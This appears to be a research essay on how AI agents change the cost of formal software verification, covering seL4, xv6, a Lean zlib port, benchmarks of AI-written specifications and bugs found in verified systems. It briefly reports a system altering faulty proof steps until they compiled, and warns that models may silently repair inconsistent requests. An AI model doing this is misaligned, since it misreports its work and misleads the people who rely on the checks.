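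The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be any smaller, so two programs that just copied their input would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover how fast the program runs or whether it can read files that other software compressed. In February 2026, work was still under way on a faster version and a proof that it matches the readable one.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had an agent test the code with 105 million fuzzing runs and found no memory errors in the verified part. But a 156-byte file could crash the unverified module that reads ZIP archives. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every running Lean program.

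De Moura reports neither hours nor fees, so none of this yields a cost ratio. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives a price for a smaller job. The blog's author wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decompressor uses a table in which each entry stands for a symbol and leads to a range of next entries. Language models proved, among other things, that the ranges for each symbol in use together cover every entry exactly once. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

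The models had to change the code that builds the table, because its original style was harder to reason about. The finished decompressor is also ten times slower than the standard one, partly because Lean is a high-level language. The cost condition does not account for this drawback.

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an attempt by GitHub's Don Syme to remove people almost entirely from the verification process. His agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems in Lean. On three real codebases they produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. Finding the bugs was useful, but the number of theorems doesn't measure how much work the agents saved, since one theorem may concern a single addition and another a whole kernel.

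### A second kernel

The closest AI-assisted equivalent to the seL4 proof is a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that students use in labs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that the proof took the two researchers 102 days, starting from the bare idea. They designed the framework and the main abstractions, and Claude Code helped write the proofs and intermediate specifications. If both researchers worked eight hours every day, they spent a total of 1,632 hours.

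| | seL4 as built | Similar kernel, seL4 team's estimate | xv6 with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 8,700 (assumed) | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | Not estimated | 1.6 million |
| People's time | 40,000 hours | 12,000 hours | About 1,600 hours |
| Time per line of code | 4.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 15 minutes |

On these figures, labour per line fell about 19-fold compared with the original seL4 project and about sixfold compared with the estimate for a similar kernel. The fairest figure is probably between the two. The 102 days, like seL4's 20 person-years, include building a new framework. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from a formal model of the processor and a mature logic for concurrent programs, neither of which existed in 2009.

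The two proofs also establish different things. The xv6 proof covers the compiled bytes running on a detailed model of a multi-core computer, while the original seL4 proof stopped at the C code. But the seL4 team proved that every kernel call finishes, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not yet proved that xv6 makes progress. Their theorem rules out wrong output but allows a system that never responds. They point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds.

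Even the sixfold saving would be enough to make verification worthwhile in the earlier worked example, if upkeep is cheap. It would cut the cost of proof from $400,000 by hand to about $67,000. With upkeep, the total would be about $137,000, just under the $150,000 that verification saves the developer.

### Keeping proofs valid

Proofs also need maintenance, because they can break when the code or the verification tools change. The seL4 team found that the size of a code change was a poor predictor of how much work it took to repair the proof. One new system call, which combined a few existing steps, took a day to design and write and less than a person-week to prove. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke properties that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

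A proof can stop working even if the program hasn't changed. Automatic solvers search by rules of thumb, and de Moura notes that an updated solver often fails to find a proof that the previous version found. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes a case at AdaCore, where he is chief product officer. Seven years earlier he had proved some memory-copying routines correct in SPARK, and the current prover no longer accepted the proof. He estimated that the repair would take several days of focused work and kept postponing it. With a few high-level hints, an AI agent repaired the proof in about an hour, most of it spent running the prover. The agent then reworked the proof so that the prover could run with a time limit of 120 seconds instead of 600.

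This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a favourable case and was reported by a company that sells the tools. The program and its specification had not changed, and the old proof still contained notes on why the code was correct. Ochem's agent didn't have to find new invariants, which a change like the one that took the seL4 team a person-year requires.

Upkeep may not need to fall as far as the cost of proof. In the worked example, with the proof at $20,000 and the specification at $40,000, verification pays for itself once upkeep drops below $90,000, a quarter less than the original $120,000. But AI also lets developers change code more often. If each repair costs a quarter as much but a team makes four times as many changes, upkeep costs the same as before.

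### What carries over to other software

The people who ran these projects chose their own targets, and successful attempts are more likely to be published. Philipp reports finishing every module attempted, apart from a brief try at a famous open problem in mathematics. Benchmarks help correct for this because they also count failures. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adapts 43 real software projects into Lean, 30 of them from Python libraries, and supplies 2,705 specifications. A project counted as solved only if an agent wrote the code and proved every specification.

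The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects. It proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones, and no agent solved 10 of the projects, even when the researchers supplied working code. The failures clustered on properties that involve several modules. Ye and colleagues found that the agents tried to prove each specification separately instead of first building the library of shared lemmas they needed. The sixfold fall in the cost of proof doesn't extend to those projects, because the agents couldn't produce the proofs within the experiment's budget.

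Expert guidance could help with such failures, but relying on it limits how many teams can save effort. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote about three times as much text in prompts as in their paper, and few software teams include anyone who could have written those prompts. Teams may no longer need special software to search for proofs, though. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that an ordinary coding agent, given a whole lemma to prove in Rocq, did better than purpose-built systems.

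Model fees are usually small compared with the cost of labour. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of proof tasks from Rust systems, GPT-5 completed 56% of tasks at an average of 52 cents per attempt when it followed a customized procedure. Counting the failed attempts, each success cost about 93 cents. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often, but *VeruSAGE-Bench* says many developers probably could not afford it.

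Checking also takes time. *SpecAgent* (2026) tests a system that writes the annotations needed to verify C programs. The system took an average of 28 minutes per program and called the verification tool about 26 times, while two rival methods called it more than 350 times. No method in the comparison cost more than about 72 cents per program. A full run of GNATprove over Philipp's collection takes hours, so a team that changes its code all day would have to limit rechecking to the affected parts.

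AI-assisted proofs can also be very long. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, ten times as many as seL4's, although it also works at a lower level. ImperialViolet warns that complicated proofs can make a checker use vast amounts of memory. Still, size alone may be less of an obstacle than it was. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved the whole xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, which few teams would have attempted by hand.

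### The cost per verified line

These projects allow rough estimates of labour cost per line for two very different guarantees. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the xv6 proof cost about $25 per line, compared with $460 for seL4. For Silver, Philipp's 16 hours of supervision covered an SSH program of 3,800 lines and two encryption schemes. If those hours produced the published SSH code, supervision took at most 15 seconds per line, or about 42 cents. Doubling that to allow for review and preparation gives 84 cents, which covers writing the code as well as proving it.

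The difference between the two rates is large enough to decide whether many products are verified. For an application of 100,000 lines, supervision at the Silver rate would cost at most $84,000, while labour at the xv6 rate would cost nearly $2.5 million. At the xv6 rate, the $20,000 assumed for a cheap proof in the worked example would cover only about 800 lines. Kernel code is unusually intricate, so typical application code may be easier to verify per line, provided somebody can specify what it should do.

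Neither rate comes from an ordinary business application. These projects also don't show what a proof costs when the programmers supervising the AI have no training in verification, or what it costs to maintain that proof over several years of changing requirements.

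## Whether writing specifications gets cheaper too

As proofs get cheaper, *S*, the cost of the specification, becomes a larger share of the total cost, as in the worked example. Dodds's essay "Specifications Don't Exist" implies that *S* will stay high for most software, however good the models become. That is true of only some kinds of program.

### A compression library and a refund rule

The main property of a compression library fits on one line:

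decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x* for every file *x*.

The code that line specifies is long. A typical compressor searches for repeated passages, replaces each with a reference to an earlier copy, gives frequent symbols shorter codes and packs everything into bytes. The property covers none of these steps, because users don't care which repeats the compressor finds as long as the file comes back intact. Engineers could replace the whole search with a faster one without changing the specification. The line is incomplete, though, because like the zlib theorem, it doesn't require the result to be any smaller. A library that reads other people's files also needs a formal definition of the file format, but a published standard usually describes the format already.

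Now take a shop that promises "a full refund on any item returned within 30 days". A customer buys three $20 shirts on a three-for-two offer, pays $40 and sends one back. The shop could refund $20, the price on the label, or $13.33, a third of what the customer paid. It could also refund nothing, because the two shirts the customer kept would have cost $40 anyway. The promise doesn't specify which amount is right, whether the 30 days start with the order or the delivery, or what happens if the customer paid partly with a gift card.

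Somebody has to make these decisions before anyone can write the specification. The specification and the program will then each have a clause for every decision, so they end up with nearly the same length and structure. A proof would catch slips, such as a programmer typing < instead of ≤ and refusing returns on the thirtieth day, but it won't help if the owner never thought about gift cards.

A specification is therefore much simpler than its implementation when users care only about the result and most of the code deals with how to produce it. The specification can't leave much out when users would notice a change to almost any branch of the code. Most products contain both kinds of code, and the shop's database is more like the compression library than the refund rule.

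Even infrastructure specifications require some decisions. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, its developers have to decide, among other things, whether items must leave in order of arrival and whether a request for memory can fail. But thousands of programs can share these decisions, unlike a refund policy, which applies to one shop.

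*AI for Program Verification* (Cadar and Roychoudhury, 2025) describes handwritten specifications as often significantly larger than the code. Its seL4 example is misleading because most of the Isabelle it counts is proof, but the paper is right that a large program needs specifications for its internal functions as well as for the whole system. AI can write most of these with little human review, because a proof fails if it relies on an internal specification that is too weak. Once every proof succeeds, the top-level property holds whatever the internal specifications are. People then need to read only the top level, which is one line for the compression library but most of the text for the refund rule.

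### Ways to avoid writing everything by hand

De Moura proposes using a slow, simple program as the specification. This suits code that is complex because it has to be fast, but the refund code has no slow version that is much simpler. The fast program must also match the simple one on details that nobody cares about, such as which of two customers called Smith comes first.

Generic properties need no product decisions. Examples are the absence of crashes and memory errors, and the rule that refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. The refund rule would expose a fault in the label-price policy, under which a customer who returned all three shirts one at a time would get $60 back on a $40 order. But it permits both of the other policies, as well as a policy of never giving refunds.

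AI can write generic properties in bulk, and a simple check can catch vacuous ones. *KaPilot* (2026) generates safety specifications for unsafe Rust, the parts of a Rust program where the compiler doesn't guarantee memory safety. A model could make anything provable by writing a precondition that no input satisfies. KaPilot therefore adds a postcondition that is always false and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is vacuous.

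Existing tests are another source. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used them to check AI-written Dafny specifications for 110 programs. Dafny verifies a call to a function using only the function's specification, so it can prove the expected answer in a test only if the specification is strong enough. A specification that requires only ascending order, for example, doesn't imply that sorting [2, 1] gives [1, 2]. After this check, a manual comparison found faults in the specifications of only four programs. Adding tests that should fail exposed those four, and the model corrected them. Developers can also derive specifications from fuzz tests. Existing tests cover only the cases somebody has considered, so they don't help a shop specify three-for-two returns if it has never tested one.

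Cadar and Roychoudhury suggest going further and inferring specifications from code, documentation and developers' discussions, but the model may then copy a bug into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that three models wrote for faulty programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was valid and consistent with the requirement. In a smaller number of cases, the verifier accepted the faulty program. The main reason was that the code had misled the model, which accounted for 82% of these cases with GPT-5.5, while specifications that were merely weak were a less common cause.

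Finally, AI could draft the specification and explain it in plain language for a person to approve. Errors may arise more often in drafting the specification than in explaining it. *LeanSide* (2026) tests a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean and back into English. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Nearly all these failures involved the translation into Lean, and only four involved the translation back into English. One cause was that the system altered faulty steps that Lean rejected until they compiled.

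This is about mathematics, but the same could easily happen with a business rule. If an owner asks for something inconsistent, the AI system may repair the request without saying so and present the repaired version for approval. Showing the owner concrete cases would probably help more than a paraphrase. An owner who sees "three shirts, one returned, refund $13.33" can object at once, but there is still a risk that nobody shows them the case that would reveal the problem.

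### How faithful AI-written specifications are

Several research groups have measured how often AI-written specifications state the right thing. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to describe eleven real systems in TLA+, and SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (May 2026) gives newer results. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used programming-contest problems, and *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) used textbook theorems. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that a verifier had already accepted.

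| Study | Subject | What the AI wrote | Result on the basic check | Result on a stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGOPS | Programs | Models of existing systems | Near 100% on syntax | About 46% on conformance to the code; 41% on required properties |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Programs | Specifications for 581 contest problems | Not a headline result | 77.8% passed every test for the best model; 51–58% for two other leading models |
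| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics | Lean versions of 227 statements | 87.2% compiled | 57.7% accepted as faithful |
| Vempaty and colleagues | Programs | Dafny solutions to coding exercises | 99.1% accepted by the verifier | 1.9% of those tied to a separately stated specification |

(Tolmach and Klaus quote 89.5% and 60.5% for the mathematics study, apparently from an earlier version.)

The SysMoBench researchers noticed the problem when Claude's polished model of Etcd, a distributed data store, turned out to be the one in the appendix of the paper on Raft, the protocol Etcd implements. SysMoBench measures conformance with a form of trace validation that checks each recorded step separately. A model of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, failed because it kept every vote a server had cast in a leadership election, while the real code keeps only the latest.

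These scores measure how well plain language models describe what code does, not what it should do. The same team's specialized agent, Specula, gets full marks on conformance and required properties, according to SIGOPS. In *Specula* (2026), the agent found 62 bugs by repeatedly comparing its model of the system with the running system, while two simpler agents found two and three. This method can't check a refund policy, because the owner may want to change what the running code does.

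Agarwal and colleagues come closest to studying the relevant task, turning a written requirement into a specification. Their hidden tests included valid and invalid inputs and right and wrong outputs, and contestants had written many of the tests to break each other's programs. Suppose the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that accepts any position of the number would let a program pass even if it returned a later one. If the specification requires each element to be larger than the one before it, it excludes lists with repeats, so a proof would not cover them. If it doesn't require the list to be sorted, it would be impossible to prove that a correct binary search meets the specification.

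Writing the program was often easier than specifying it. When asked for ordinary Python, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 153 of 187 contest problems for which it had written a wrong specification. It also missed errors when reviewing its own work, approving 49 of 191 faulty specifications. Contest rules are unusually precise, so most everyday requirements would be harder to specify.

The 1.9% in *Verified but Vacuous* does not measure how well models write specifications when asked, because Vempaty and colleagues were reproducing an earlier method whose prompt did not ask for a postcondition. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had none. The figure does show that a program can be called "verified" when little has been proved about it.

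The researchers' own system, which ties every proof to a stated specification, gives more informative results. On two sets of Rust exercises, 11% and 15% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests, although errors in translation or in the tests may explain some failures. On one set, the researchers also checked whether the specifications accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Of 1,316 programs that had a proof and passed the tests, 535 (41%) had specifications that passed all of these checks. A specification can fail them even when the program is right. For the list [5, 3, 7], for example, "the maximum is at least 0" accepts the correct answer, 7, but also accepts 0.

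The mathematics results show how quickly translation can improve. Zhang and colleagues' agent, built on GPT-5.2, could compile its Lean and revise it. This feedback was the main reason so many more of its statements compiled, but nearly half of the extra statements were not accepted as faithful. Without tools, GPT-5.2 had 21% of its statements accepted, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83%. An AI review of the 54 statements that compiled but were rejected found only four real errors and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2.

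That suggests these models rarely mistranslate textbook mathematics, where the meaning of most statements is already settled. The result calls for caution because no human reviewed the accepted statements, the textbooks are public and may have been in the training data, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work.

### How much judgement remains

Better models should greatly reduce the work of checking translations. Suppose AI writes 1,000 specifications and a second model reviews them, wrongly rejecting 10% of the good ones and accepting 10% of the bad ones, the rates Zhang and colleagues use for illustration. If 30% of the specifications are bad, the reviewer flags 270 bad and 70 good ones, so a person has to read 340, and the reviewer misses 30 bad ones. If only 1% are bad, the person reads 108 and the reviewer misses one. At the 26% miss rate that Agarwal and colleagues measured, it would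 miss two or three.

The number of product decisions won't fall in the same way. A hypothetical shop with 200 rules like the refund policy, each with ten open questions, has 2,000 questions to settle. If AI turns each one into a concrete case that the owner can answer in five minutes, answering them all takes 167 hours, or about $17,000 at $100 an hour. If two people have to discuss each question for half an hour, the cost is $200,000, more than the $150,000 that verification saved in the worked example. These numbers are invented, and no study cited here measures the real ones.

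The shop has to settle some of these questions anyway, so verification adds only the work of answering the rest. Without a specification, a programmer or an AI system picks an answer while writing the code, and many of the unusual cases never come up. AI could also choose sensible defaults for the specification and ask the owner only about the important choices. That would save time, but for the defaults, the proof would show only that the code follows choices the owner never saw. Models would also have to recognize which choices matter, and in March 2026 Wayne still found them poor at proposing properties.

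Within a few years, translating a precise requirement into a formal specification will most likely take very little effort. For software like the compression library, a person would need to read perhaps a page. For software like the refund rule, *S* will fall much less, because most of what remains is the time people need to decide what they want.

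## How much of a deployed system a proof covers

In his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley gave a proof that a short binary search program was correct, and he also tested it. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by checking the middle element and discarding the half that can't contain the number. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's program had a bug. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had contained the same bug for about nine years before the bug broke somebody's program.

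The bug is an overflow in the midpoint calculation, which also affects merge sort. The proof relied on the average of two positions lying between them, which is true of ideal integers. But Java's 32-bit integers can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If the search has narrowed to positions 1,000,000,000 to 1,200,000,000, their sum wraps round to −2,094,967,296. The program halves it and looks for an element at position −1,047,483,648, and Java stops the program with an error.

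As with merge sort, an automatic solver can catch the overflow if it works with 32-bit integers instead of unbounded ones. Writing the midpoint as *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2 avoids the problem, because no intermediate result is larger than *high*. Bloch also suggested a fix for C, but a reader pointed out that the C standard didn't guarantee it would work, and Bloch corrected it in 2008.

### From a proved function to a working service

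Suppose a shop uses a correct binary search, with the right model of integers, to look up orders. The lookup still depends on the compiler to translate the search faithfully, the run-time library to supply memory, the operating system and processor to run it properly, and an administrator to connect the server to the right database. The network may lose a request or deliver it twice. If a warehouse worker types the wrong order number, the search may return another customer's order even though it is working correctly.

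Failures in these layers limit *r*, the share of losses that a proof removes. Developers can extend a proof to more of the layers, and seL4 shows how far this can go.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

The 2009 seL4 proof extended down to the C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the team still assumes and describes some later work.

| Assumed correct | What could go wrong | Later work |
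|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Correct C becomes wrong machine code | Removed on 32-bit Arm and RISC-V, where tools can prove that the compiled kernel matches the C |
| Assembly code | Errors in about 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel | Other groups have verified assembly code, but seL4's is still assumed |
| Hardware | A chip is faulty, or somebody has tampered with it | Remains |
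| Cache and address-translation management | The kernel uses stale data or addresses | Other groups have verified similar functions, but seL4's are still assumed |
| Boot code | Errors in about 1,200 lines that set up the kernel | The team proved an earlier version correct, but the current proof leaves it out |
| The kernel's own use of virtual memory | The team missed a condition that it needed to prove | Partly removed; people still have to judge whether the list of conditions is complete |
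| Devices with direct memory access | A device overwrites the kernel | Remains, unless the system has no such devices or their drivers are verified |
| No hidden information channels (confidentiality proof only) | Secrets leak through timing | Remains |

Direct memory access lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor, so the kernel's usual memory protection doesn't apply. A faulty driver for such a device could make it overwrite the kernel, which an ordinary driver can't do. The seL4 team therefore requires these drivers to be verified for the proof to hold for the whole system.

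The original proof covered 7,500 of the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the boot code. That is about 83% of the kernel's source code when the assembly is included in the total. This share is high, but the proofs hold only for certain processors and settings, and the seL4 project notes that some properties haven't been proved for all of them. The security proofs also assume that the system is configured correctly, so they don't guarantee that two programs are isolated if the developer has given both access to the same memory.

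The seL4 team thinks these assumptions are much more likely to cause problems than an error in the proof assistant. Proof assistants do have bugs, though. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean accepting a bogus short proof.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research prototypes that each keep copies of data on several servers. The researchers looked for bugs by reviewing the code and using fuzzing to imitate network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs. None were in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, even though the researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs and the study took more than eight months.

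Eleven bugs involved the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk. For example, Verdi periodically saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between those steps lost the data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so a repeated message could overwrite newer data with an old value.

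One shim-layer bug crashed a Verdi function that had been generated from proved code. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that collected the missing requests called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The proof did not cover memory use.

Three bugs were in verification tools. One was in IronFleet's build tool, which stopped reading Dafny's output at the line that reported no errors, so it missed a later message that the solver had crashed. The build tool could therefore report any program as verified. The last two bugs were in specifications. The researchers demonstrated the one in IronFleet by changing seven lines to switch off the code that ignores duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about this gap and did not consider it a bug.

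The faulty components were usually only a few hundred lines long. Tests aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs, so a team can find much of what a proof misses without retesting everything. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim-layer bugs.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Jones (2017), in a mailing-list post titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objects that verified systems should be compared with software made reliable by other techniques using the same resources. The study doesn't allow that comparison, but it does suggest that proofs eliminated a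 kind of bug that mature systems still have.

A formal specification alone may not prevent protocol bugs. Two of the unverified systems, LogCabin and Etcd, implement Raft, which has a formal specification in TLA+, yet they had three such bugs between them. The testing company Antithesis argues that the code depends on the programmers' assumptions even if the design is sound.

### A verified compiler under random testing

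Compilers allow a closer comparison because researchers can run the same tests on verified and unverified ones. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported on three years of testing compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, that compiler was probably wrong.

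Researchers found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. According to Fonseca and colleagues, 11 were in CompCert, Leroy's verified compiler. Six of those 11 produced wrong code without warning, all in CompCert's unverified front end, which processes the source code before the proved stages. In one, CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned number, which made it very large, so the program wrongly found −1 to be greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1.

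Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert generated an offset of −44,432 for a field that can't go below −32,768, but the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction.

Csmith mainly targets the middle stages of a compiler, which transform and optimize the program. The researchers found bugs there in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert. After they reported bugs in CompCert's front end, its main developer extended the proof to cover more of that code. The researchers then used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no wrong-code errors in the version under development in early 2011. This is good evidence for verification because they looked hardest in the part the proof covered.

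### Verified cryptography and the Lean zlib port

HACL\* is a verified cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the library's record over nine years. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of code from verified source and add 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs, about 1.3% of the total. The developers twice found errors in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the stubs, for instance in code that handles byte order on different processors.

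Bhargavan works at Cryspen, which develops a newer library called libcrux. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order bug that caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum encryption. The other four were in specifications and proofs. One of these was a wrong specification of multiplication, which undermined proofs about code for Intel processors.

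Cryspen fixed several of the bugs, and its security advisory, GCVE (2026), credits Kobeissi with reporting some of them first. But Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputed this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). They disagree partly about whether "verified code" includes specifications and proofs. A program can be correct even if its specification is wrong, but the proof then doesn't give users the assurance they expect.

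Libcrux's proofs also depend on a translator. Cryspen writes the newer algorithms in Rust, uses a tool called hax to translate them into F\*, a language for verification, and proves properties of the translated version. Kobeissi (2026) argues in *Verification Facade* that hax can distort security-relevant behaviour, so a valid proof about the F\* version may not apply to the Rust code.

Both bugs that kirancodes found in the AI-written zlib port were outside the verified code. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean up to then, so other Lean programs could have had the same weakness even if their proofs were valid.

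### Two sound proofs and a broken Wi-Fi connection

A system can be vulnerable even when each of its parts has a valid security proof. When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a new key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reports that researchers proved in 2005 that this key stays secret. Other researchers had proved the encryption method secure. *Falling through the KRACKs* (Cryptography Engineering, 2017) explains how an attack on the combination, found by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens in 2017, can let an attacker decrypt and forge traffic.

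The encryption method generates a stream of bits from the key and a packet number, then combines it with the data. It is secure only if no packet number is used twice with the same key. The device installs the key after the third handshake message and sends the fourth as a reply. If the reply gets lost, the access point sends the third message again. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and reset the packet number, so an attacker could make packet numbers repeat by blocking the reply.

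Suppose the device encrypts messages *p*₁ and *p*₂ with the same stream *k*. The attacker sees *c*₁ = *p*₁ ⊕ *k* and *c*₂ = *p*₂ ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Combining the two encrypted messages cancels *k*:

*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

If the attacker can guess *p*₁, perhaps because it is a standard network message, they can use the equation to compute *p*₂. The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem remains true. The theorem's model left out the repeated third message, and nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure together. Researchers later reproduced the attack in a more detailed formal model and proved that certain countermeasures stop it.

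### When verified components fit together

De Moura claims that if each component is proved against a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction". A commenter in an online discussion of de Moura's essay objected that correct components can interact in ways that violate a property of the whole system. The commenter called this one of the most common ways verified code fails in production, but gave no figures.

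The Wi-Fi attack supports the objection, but it also shows why de Moura asks for a shared specification. The encryption method depends on the handshake never reinstalling a key with its packet number reset. If a shared specification had included this requirement, and the model had included repeated messages, the proof would have failed and exposed the flaw.

Proofs of components combine safely if each component guarantees everything the others assume about it, and if the components affect each other only in ways the specification describes. Somebody also has to prove that the guarantees together give users what they want. Suppose Alice blocks calls from Carol, but Bob forwards his calls to Alice. If forwarded calls show Bob's number, Carol can reach Alice by calling Bob. Both features work as specified, but neither specification requires that Carol can't reach Alice.

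Proofs that a system makes progress can fail because their assumptions are circular. Suppose one program locks file A and then file B, while another locks B and then A. Each will finish if the other eventually releases its lock. But if each takes its first lock at the same moment, both wait forever. Circular assumptions cause fewer problems in proofs that something bad never happens. If both components start correctly, and each behaves correctly as long as the other has so far, neither can be the first to go wrong.

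Limits on resource use and timing have to cover the whole system. Two programs that each use at most 600 megabytes of memory may together need more than a computer with 1,000 megabytes can provide. A shared specification could limit each program to 500, but then the developers have to prove that each program stays within the tighter limit. The same applies to programs that share a processor and have to meet deadlines.

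Bhargavan warns that compilers may also turn constant-time code into code that branches on secrets. Such a compiler can still be functionally correct, because the program's results stay the same. Cryspen therefore doesn't claim to have proved that its compiled libraries resist timing attacks.

De Moura's claim holds for properties that the shared specification covers, if the components interact only as the specification describes. Teams can reasonably expect fewer integration bugs from verified components, but they will still need to test the whole system.

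### Where the remaining failures come from

The case studies above found 42 bugs in total.

| Verified software | Bugs | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems | 16 | 11 in the shim layer, 3 in tools, 2 in specifications |
| CompCert | 11 | At least 6 in the unverified front end and 2 in the processor model |
| Libcrux and a related library | 13 | 9 in unverified code, 4 in specifications and proofs |
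| Lean zlib port | 2 | 1 in the unverified archive reader, 1 in Lean's runtime |

Most of the bugs were outside the proved part, but this is partly true by definition. If a program violates a supposedly proved property, an assumption, specification or tool must be wrong. The comparisons with unverified software are more informative. Other compilers had many bugs in the same stages that CompCert's developers had proved correct, and all four unverified distributed systems had protocol bugs.

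How much a proof helps therefore depends on what share of failures the proved part would otherwise cause. For compilers, the share is probably large, since Csmith found many bugs in the middle stages. For the distributed systems, it is small: 12 of the 555 reported bugs, about 2%, were in the protocols, while 230 were in storage on individual servers and 160 were in management tools.

If all these bugs were equally costly, a perfect proof of the protocol would give *r* = 0.02. In the earlier example, where the developer bears 30% of a $1 million loss, that would save about $6,500. Eliminating the storage bugs would save about $124,000. Protocol bugs may cost more than average because they can corrupt every copy of the data, but each would have to cost many times as much as a storage bug for the two savings to be equal.

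Proofs that take less work could raise *r* by letting developers cover more of the system. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that verifying the communication code would have prevented about half of the shim-layer bugs. CompCert's developer extended the proof to some of the code where Csmith had found errors. The storage code might be a better first target than the protocol, although researchers have usually chosen to verify protocols.

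## Code review and testing as alternatives to proof

Developers already review and test storage code, like other software, to find bugs. The better these methods work, the smaller *L* is in the cost condition, and the less a proof can save. AI is improving both methods, but it also produces much more code to check, so *L* could rise or fall.

### Whether human review can keep pace

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. By April 2026 each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

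| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. On these figures, the number of pull requests with a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reviewers handled most of their extra load by approving changes without comment. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author.

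Quality didn't visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI review may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may have rarely caught anything serious. The damage may also not have shown up yet, since these measures miss security holes and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The results from He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, three times as many changes would bring three times as many faults, which would raise *L*.

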